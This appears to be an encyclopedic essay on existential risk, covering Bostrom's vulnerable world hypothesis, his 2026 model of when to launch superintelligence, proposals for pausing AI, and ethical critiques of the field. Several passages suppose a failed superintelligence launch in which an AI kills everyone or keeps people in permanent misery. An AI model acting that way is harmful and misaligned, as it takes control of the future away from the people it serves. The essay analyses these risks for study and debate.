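Slowing a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate, while speeding a protective one may require only one willing funder. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider releasing something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

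Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when the project is beneficial. If 20 funders each have a 10% chance of recognising a valuable defence, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pay for it. This is a strong reason to concentrate on the protective half of Bostrom's principle, although one small grant may not be enough to complete the defence.

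People with no responsibility for the overall order make most decisions about technology. Companies develop what they can sell, and researchers tend to work on what grants will fund. Nielsen (2024) therefore sees the main problem as aligning markets and the other institutions of a liberal society with differential development. Governments could do some of this by buying vaccines in advance or making companies pay for the harm their products cause. Sandberg expects new money for protective research to meet less resistance than cuts to an established field.

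Rivalry makes restraint harder. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

Competition does not always have this effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses a model in which states can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Better relations between rivals could therefore make a safer order easier to achieve, even if they keep competing.

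### Force as a last resort

In 2002 Bostrom was willing to support using force against a country that refused to join a system for controlling assemblers. He argued that developing the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression, because it would endanger everyone more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attack should do no more than necessary, and that the attackers might owe the country's people compensation. He wanted governments to act before the danger was demonstrated, since the demonstration might kill everyone.

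The argument is hard to reject if a country is about to release something that will destroy the biosphere. But governments would have to act on a forecast, and Bostrom's own ranking shows how uncertain such forecasts are. He put the misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, yet nearly a quarter of a century later nobody has built an assembler. A false alarm could start a major war, especially if the accused country had nuclear weapons. The threat of attack would also encourage countries to hide their research, which would make a shared system of inspection harder to run.

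### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers dangers that would last too long to be solved by developing technologies in a better order. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

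To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep the discovery secret without explaining why, and every explanation would have spread it further. A ban on physics research would have made people wonder what the government was hiding. In reality, nuclear bombs need several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck.

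The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, with a few wanting to cause destruction. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

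| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Emissions that warm the planet by 15–20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

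Differential development can shorten a period of vulnerability by making a defence available sooner. It is not enough if a defence is impossible or will always be much harder to build than the weapon.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would also do little about Type 1. Suppose a disaster would require somewhere between one and 100,000 willing attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of disaster by log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5, or about six percentage points. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing within countries and strong global governance.

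### Surveillance and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone to intervene. He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He adds that an emergency might leave only hours or days to act, while the system would take years to build. This is a reason to prepare it before anyone knows which technology will make it necessary.

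Even very accurate surveillance would make many mistakes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon if it were easy to make, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million, or about a thousand for each real attacker. If it also missed one attacker in a thousand, eight would remain free, and a single attacker with an engineered virus might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

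Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He discusses these dangers only briefly, saying they are already well known and he is not judging the overall balance. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a security policy built on existential risk would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

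The danger of tyranny matters especially because Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below existential catastrophe. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. If such a disaster had a 20% chance of happening and humanity had a 95% chance of recovering from it, the existential risk would be 1%. If surveillance cut the chance of disaster to 2% but added a 3% chance of permanent tyranny, the existential risk would rise to 3.1%. For a weapon that would kill everyone, the same system would lower the existential risk from 20% to about 5%.

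The case for universal surveillance is therefore much stronger against a weapon that would kill everyone than against one that would destroy cities. Nobody knows which kind will arrive, if either does, so building the system in advance means accepting a definite risk of tyranny for protection that may prove unnecessary. Buterin objects that the central authority may itself be a source of the danger, as when governments fund risky research on viruses.

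Bostrom also suggests narrower measures. These would protect against fewer black balls but give governments much less power. Laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines to make it, and people who work with dangerous pathogens could undergo background checks. Sandberg recommends improving the software that screens DNA orders, because comparing orders with a list of known pathogens may miss a new one. Governments could introduce all of these measures now without watching everyone, and suppliers could still serve ordinary medical research.

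## How long to delay a dangerous but beneficial technology

Slowing a dangerous technology also delays its benefits. The choice is painful for transhumanists, who hope that some of the most dangerous technologies will cure ageing. Anyone who dies before the cure arrives may lose centuries of life, but if people rush and the technology kills everyone, nobody gets the cure. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that safety should come far ahead of speed, but in 2026 he found that a large risk may be worth taking to save time, mainly because this time he counted only people alive now.

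### The cost of delay on the impersonal view

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, about 10²³ could be alive at once. If each lived for a century, each century of delay in settling the stars would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer per second. Including minds that run on computers would raise the figure to about 10²⁹ per second.

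Bostrom concludes that safety should matter far more than speed to a utilitarian. Suppose the stars can support people for a billion years. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one percentage point increase in the chance of losing everything. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, far longer than the years or decades by which people could realistically delay a technology.

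This comparison leaves out the other dangers that continue while people wait. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and the new technology would end them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. On the impersonal view, this added risk is a much better reason to move quickly than the lives lost to a later start.

The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from settling space late, but the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use it for the loss if humanity never settles space.

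Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person then alive, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to enjoy the wealth of a civilisation spread across space. If so, they had far more to lose, whether from extinction or from dying of old age first. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would have to weigh these two dangers against each other, and Bostrom did not work out how.

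### Launching now or never

Bostrom attempted the calculation in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He objects to other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

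World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people alive today will live for another 40 years on average. If superintelligence led to a cure for ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

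$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because of the hoped-for cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to about 33%. Bostrom also allows for improvements in the quality of life. If those 60 years were twice as good as life is today, they would count as 120, and the threshold would be about 67%.

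### Choosing a launch date

Few people who want a delay want it to last for ever, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety research reduces that probability at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, the remaining life expectancy of people alive today is

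$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best waiting time is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

If this gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately.

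This example uses the formulas from the paper's appendix but does not appear in the paper. Suppose the annual risk of death is 2.5%, the initial risk from launching is 50%, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, so *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

| Wait | People still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 years |
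| 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 years |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.3% | 429 years |
| For ever | – | – | 40 years |

The best delay is about 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive today would die of other causes in that time, but the launch would be much less likely to kill the rest. The formula implies that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to 18.6%, whatever it was at the start. If the risk started at 80%, reaching that level would take about 14 years.

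In Bostrom's model, very slow and very fast safety research are both reasons to launch early. If research cut a 50% risk by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that it would be best to launch immediately. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be only about four years, by which time the risk would be about 3%. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If the risk is extremely high and research does not reduce it at all, it is best never to launch.

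The model overestimates the harm of short waits. With a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people die late in life. With a 0.8% annual risk, the formula gives a best wait of about 20 years, when the risk from launching is about 6%. The true best wait is probably between 9 and 20 years, since people now alive will face a higher risk of death as they grow older.

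The impersonal view favours a longer wait. If other hazards carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until superintelligence removes them, and safety research proceeds as in the example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is highest if people wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of about 0.9%. If there were no other hazards, Bostrom's 2003 figure of ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk reduction would justify waiting about 170 years, though research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk by 10% a year for that long. In the 2026 paper, he leaves the impersonal view for future work.

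### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about what happens to them in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year, which changes *m*₀ + *r* in the formula for the best wait to *m*₀ + *r* + 0.03. He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. The table applies his formulas to the same example.

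| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good afterwards | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discounting, life equally good | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| No discounting, life twice as good | 9.2 years | 18.9% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32.4% |

Discounting lengthens the wait if life would be no better after the launch, because centuries of extra life count for less relative to the next few decades. If life would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. But with 3% discounting, the best wait never falls below about 3.6 years, even if later life is infinitely good, because waiting improves people's chances of reaching it.

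Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom therefore adds a level of risk aversion taken from health economics. In the example with 3% discounting and life twice as good, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to between 8 and 9 years.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

These calculations assume that people could launch artificial general intelligence (AGI) today. Bostrom's fuller model has one period before AGI is ready and another between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive at the start of the second period, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He thinks progress will slow after a year or so, once they have made the easiest improvements.

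Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI is ready, then falls at a rate of 70% a year for four months and by 25% over the following year. After those 16 months it is about 10%. If it then falls by only 5% a year, halving it again will take more than 13 years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is therefore between a few months and a few years. In some, it's also worth developing AGI faster, so that the most productive safety research can start sooner. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

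A fixed pause is not ideal if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals the risk from launching it at that moment. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at measuring moderate risks. If the risk stayed constant, a system would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time at a 10% risk, 51% of the time at a 20% risk, and less than 1% of the time at an 80% risk. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

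The best length for a pause also depends on other risks and on medical progress. Waiting would become more dangerous if AI systems just short of AGI helped people make biological weapons. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, far fewer people would die during the pause. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most of them could expect to live that long.

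The advice to hurry first is risky if people can't be sure of stopping later. In the example that starts at 20%, people who reached AGI quickly but could not pause would launch at twice the risk they had planned. Bostrom favours a pause by the leading company, which could use its lead for extra safety work, but he says any lead is now only a few months. The United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check compliance.

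He is more worried about long pauses enforced by governments. They might drive research underground or into military programmes, lead to totalitarian controls, or gradually become permanent. If computers kept improving during a pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is, so they don't show that a pause would usually be worse than carrying on.

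### Objections and replies

Bostrom's averages combine the interests of people with very different amounts to lose. An 80-year-old with cancer may not survive even a short delay, whereas a healthy child could wait decades. He notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. Old people may want a longer delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects young people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly balance this.

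Because the simple rule compares averages, it can also favor terrible outcomes. Bostrom writes that *x* can stand for the expected fraction of people killed as well as for the chance that everyone dies. Suppose launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is better than 40, so the simple rule would favor launching. Adding his usual degree of risk aversion lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. The rule ignores the wrong done to the people killed, which is a strong objection to using it as a moral guide.

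The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A failed launch might be much worse than extinction if an AI, or the people who controlled it, could keep everyone else in permanent misery. Suppose half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life would be good. The highest probability of failure that would justify an immediate launch would then fall from 97% to about 65%.

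In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people do not value a longer life the way the model assumes. He thinks they would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about future generations, which the model leaves out.

The operation analogy has a related weakness: a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that endangered everyone. Häggström thinks the launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people, though not everyone's consent, since requiring that would amount to a ban. People who would die during a delay may not have consented to it either, but they would die of existing causes, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have had long lives.

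Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while saying that he is only exploring one moral view, so that he can later deny responsibility for reckless advice. Bostrom's paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Replying to other critics, Bostrom said that he did not regard the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more complicated view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implied. He added that governments already spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

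This is a reasonable defence of the research, but readers could easily miss the qualification. The paper has "existing people" in its title and names the person-affecting view in its text, but it states the comparison with surgery as a general truth. Even modest concern for future people could change the recommendation. In the main example, people now alive would lose about a tenth of their expected remaining life if the wait were 20 years instead of 9.4, but the risk of extinction would fall from 18.6% to 6%.

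Other critics complained that the model leaves out the chance that people will find another way to live longer. Bostrom replied that progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), would justify a longer wait. But he said progress against ageing had been slow and very few people had chosen cryonics. A transhumanist who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to support both anti-ageing medicine and cryonics.

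Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares propose a much longer delay in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes it, they want countries to enforce an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities it needs and research into better algorithms. They believe building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They do not seem to want a permanent ban, and they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help people build superintelligence safely.

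Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. At a 99% risk, launching superintelligence immediately would give people an average of 14 more years, compared with 40 if they never launched it, so launching would fail his own simple rule. Under his timing model, the best choice would be to wait about 16 years if safety research cut that risk by 10% a year, and never to launch if research made no difference. The case for a very long ban therefore depends on how fast people could make superintelligence safer, and on whether a ban could last without the harms he fears from long pauses.

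### Current proposals for pacing AI

AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's figures for OpenAI's suggested yardstick, which is how well a model predicts text after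 the first stage of training. In the same piece, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he warned that the yardstick misses much of what makes models capable. It could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it does not measure.

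## Whose future the categories describe: political and ethical objections

Critics of existential risk research argue that a small and unusual group of people decided which futures count as catastrophes, and that donors and governments have begun to act on those decisions.

### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this complaint in *Democratising Risk*, which they posted in December 2021 and revised for a book in 2024. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

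Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism has shaped the field from the start. Total utilitarians believe that the best world has the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes a world better. Strong longtermists believe that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future. Someone who holds all three views will think that failing to reach technological maturity would be a disaster, and that preventing this failure matters more than almost anything else.

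Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every writer in the field holds all of these beliefs. They base their claim that the approach dominates partly on citation counts. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations, compared with 24 for Liu and colleagues' paper on vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough, since the vulnerabilities paper was only three years old.

Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that few people share the three beliefs. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. But no rival theory had a majority, so a field that had to wait for philosophers to agree on one could never begin. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered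 only members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanism's premises. They also grant that an unpopular moral view may be correct.

Critics have a stronger argument from the classification itself. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years in which people live sustainably and equitably without much new technology. Being in the same class does not imply that the two outcomes are equally bad, but maxipok treats them alike.

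Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level first, and then to enter a long period of discussion about what its potential is, which he calls the "Long Reflection". But people can't know whether they have protected their potential until they have some idea of what it is. Ord can reply that almost everyone wants to avoid an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter, whatever they think of the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction. The reply doesn't work for a permanent ban on human enhancement, which some people would consider a safeguard and others a dystopia.

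### Letting more people decide

Cremer and Kemp propose, among other remedies, studying the probability of disasters separately from how bad they would be. Scientists could then estimate the risk of extinction without agreeing on what makes a good society. Forecasters could easily do part of this by publishing a separate figure for each outcome. Journalists often report Ord's figure of one in six as a chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 6% chance of extinction this century, 2% of unrecovered collapse, 3% of permanent tyranny and 5% of a comfortable plateau. The total is 16%, but a reader who does not think the plateau is a catastrophe can subtract it and get 11%.

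The other main remedy is democracy. Cremer and Kemp want surveys and citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks are worth taking, and they want ordinary people to approve the resulting policies. They expect this to make the decisions better as well as fairer. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers did better than a group of the best individuals. That result assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. Diversity might therefore help a group estimate the chance of a pandemic, but the result gives less reason to expect help in deciding whether a plateau is a disaster.

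Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a restraint on governments, which have often used emergencies to gain power. The nuclear threat led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and to hide much of its military policy from voters. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. They fear that the threat of extinction would be used to justify still more extreme measures, including the universal surveillance that Bostrom has discussed. They argue that citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a distant utopia.

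But future people can't vote or sit in an assembly. A commenter on Cremer's forum post about the paper complained that the paper does not discuss this difficulty. Living voters might also give extinction a lower priority than Cremer and Kemp expect, as Americans did when Coleman and colleagues asked them to rank it among other issues. The wording of the question changed the answers a great deal, so an assembly's decision could depend heavily on how its organisers phrase the question.

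The same reader thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted claims without arguing for them. For example, Cremer and Kemp write that nobody has fully explained why speeding up some technologies and slowing others would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. At least part of the reason is that one funder can speed up a vaccine, but a ban needs almost every country to cooperate. They do have a good counterexample to the idea that bans never work. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against using the weather as a weapon seems to have curtailed further research.

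Another dispute concerned a future without industry. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why someone who valued virtue, freedom or equality would find this abhorrent. A commenter replied that nearly half of all children might die in such a society. That is a good reply, because people don't have to be transhumanists or utilitarians to want their children to live. But the reply doesn't apply to a society that keeps modern medicine and gives up only the most dangerous research.

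Cremer writes that the paper went through 28 versions and that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending donors. Several people who made funding decisions, including MacAskill, replied that they welcomed such criticism, and he offered to help pay for more of it. These replies were reassuring, but the field still depended on a few rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on risks from AI. Researchers who depend on one donor may keep quiet even if the donor would never punish them.

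### The charge of eugenics

Torres makes the harsher charge that the field's ideas descend from eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres describes an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a graduate student. Bostrom wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear the statement. He repudiated the email and apologised for it in January 2023. Torres finds the apology inadequate, partly because Bostrom said he would leave experts to debate whether genes play any role in such differences.

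The charge also concerns Bostrom's classification, which lists "dysgenic" pressures as one of its crunches. Eugenicists used the word to express their fear that people they considered inferior were having too many children. Their policies included forced sterilisation, which some 20,000 people suffered in California between 1909 and 1979.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children "in some places", and that over a very long time humans might evolve to be more fertile but less intelligent. He then gave reasons to discount the danger. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although researchers had not settled whether important abilities had really improved. He expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. He also thought human evolution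 was too slow to have much effect before other developments made the issue irrelevant. Torres quotes the passage but stops before these reasons.

The quotation alone doesn't show that Bostrom dismissed the danger. But his reasons don't fully answer the charge, because one is that parents will be able to select their children's genes, which Torres regards as a new kind of eugenics. Torres also notes that Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 book chapter. One of the old papers they cited for it compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white people.

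In the transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom condemned the coercion in earlier eugenics programmes and rejected their "racialist and classist assumptions". He wanted parents to decide for themselves whether to have children and whether to use genetic technology. Offering a couple an embryo test is very different from sterilising them against their will, but parents might still feel pressure to enhance their children if everyone else did. Bostrom suggested that parents may have a moral responsibility to use safe enhancements, though he thought the law should leave this to their consciences.

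In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the charge to the companies trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their argument that the beliefs behind the goal of building AGI have roots in British and American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors, discriminatory attitudes and visions of both paradise and doom. They also argue that companies warn of extinction to present themselves as humanity's protectors, which draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

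There is good evidence that transhumanism has some roots in eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, helped to develop the statistical idea of correlation, and doctors can use correlations to study disease without accepting his views about heredity. Similarly, the chance that an engineered virus will kill everyone does not depend on who first worried about it.

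The scheme's origins are still a reason to check whether old assumptions remain in it. The "dysgenic" crunch clearly came from the eugenics tradition, and deleting it would not change the definition of existential risk or the other classes. The idea that greater intelligence makes a future more desirable is harder to remove from the transhumanist parts of the scheme, although the case against extinction doesn't depend on it.

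The claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI is also doubtful. Companies and governments have ordinary commercial and military reasons to want powerful machines. Gebru and Torres associate Andreessen and Buterin with the bundle, although Andreessen opposes restrictions on technology and Buterin would support a temporary pause in an emergency. Torres also counts Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, among the figures longtermists admire. Membership in the bundle is therefore a poor predictor of which policy someone supports.

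Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a machine with a definite purpose but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything at all. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks. People who fear that AGI will end the world could accept this recommendation, and some of them already want companies to stop building more general systems.

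### Futures worse than extinction

Another group of critics thinks that the categories pay too little attention to suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made this argument in a 2016 paper on reducing risks of astronomical suffering, and Gloor and Kaj Sotala applied it to superintelligence in 2017. They worry about "suffering risks", or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. A cruel dictator might cause such suffering deliberately, or it might be a side effect, for instance if a superintelligent machine ran vast numbers of programs that could feel pain, or if settlers spread wild animals to other planets.

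Bostrom's categories can include futures full of torture, and his 2013 grid left room for a "hellish" severity worse than death. But the definitions are based on how much of humanity's potential is lost, and extinction already loses all of it. A future full of torture therefore falls into the same class as an empty one, and Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the empty one.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. A new technology would raise the chance of the good future to 85% and cut the chance of extinction to 10%, but add a 5% chance of a future full of suffering. Maxipok favours the technology because the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe rises from 80% to 85%. If the future full of suffering is worth −100, however, the expected value stays at 80, and if it is worth −200, the expected value falls to 75.

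One way to amend the categories would be to record the size of the loss instead of asking only whether it passes a threshold. Greaves's test compares the expected value that an event destroys with the expected value that extinction would destroy. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$L = \frac{E[V]-E_C[V]}{E[V]-E_X[V]}$$

*L* is 1 for extinction. If the future is worth 50 on average and extinction is worth 0, a plateau worth 5 has an *L* of 0.9 and a terrible future worth −100 has an *L* of 3. Anyone comparing policies could then count the terrible future as three times as great a loss as extinction. The measure fails for a pessimist who expects the future to be worse than extinction, because the denominator becomes negative.

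Even this amendment would miss some s-risks. If 99% of the 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth in Bostrom's cautious estimate were excellent and 1% were miserable, most utilitarians would say that humanity had fulfilled nearly all of its potential. Yet the miserable lives would number 10¹⁴, more than 800 times as many as the people who have ever been born. This would probably be an s-risk on Sotala and Gloor's definition but not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's. A classification that took suffering seriously would therefore need to record the amount of suffering separately from the value of the future as a whole.

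People who give suffering much more weight than happiness may conclude that human survival does more harm than good. Writers on s-risks generally don't try to bring about extinction. Althaus and Gloor recommend cooperating with people who have other values, and Sotala and Gloor point out that a well-designed superintelligence could also prevent much suffering. Much of the practical work on s-risks overlaps with other work on existential risk, such as preventing permanent tyranny. The two kinds of work can still conflict, because a measure that only helps humanity survive also preserves the chance of a terrible future.

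The strength of the objection depends on how likely such futures are. Few people want to create suffering for its own sake, so deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale may be very improbable. Suffering as a side effect of something profitable is easier to imagine, because people already raise billions of farm animals in poor conditions for cheap food.

### Crary on injustice and the climate

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), objects that concern for trillions of future people obscures the suffering of those alive now. Her main example is climate change. Ord writes that warming of 13°C would be an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15°C. Crary finds it appalling to ask whether warming would kill everyone or "only" billions when people are already dying from it.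 Those dying are disproportionately Indigenous people and others whom past injustice left vulnerable.

Part of this objection applies even if extinction is all that matters. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000 over the next century, but he also thinks warming makes other disasters more likely. Suppose the other risks add up to 16%, and warming raises each of them by a twentieth. That adds 0.8 percentage points, eight times his figure for climate change itself. Ranking hazards by the damage they do on their own can therefore make climate policy look much less important than it is.

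Crary's deeper objection is to the method of adding up well-being from what utilitarians have called "the point of view of the universe". She thinks that people can't understand racism or colonialism this way, because they also need to know the history and the institutions that keep an injustice going. She dismisses as empty the question of whether adding happy people makes the world better. She also criticises Ord and MacAskill for proposing clean energy and emissions agreements while leaving the economic system alone. MacAskill has said that he wants systemic change and that companies like Shell should go out of business, but Crary calls this empty rhetoric because he recommends achieving it by donating to charities.

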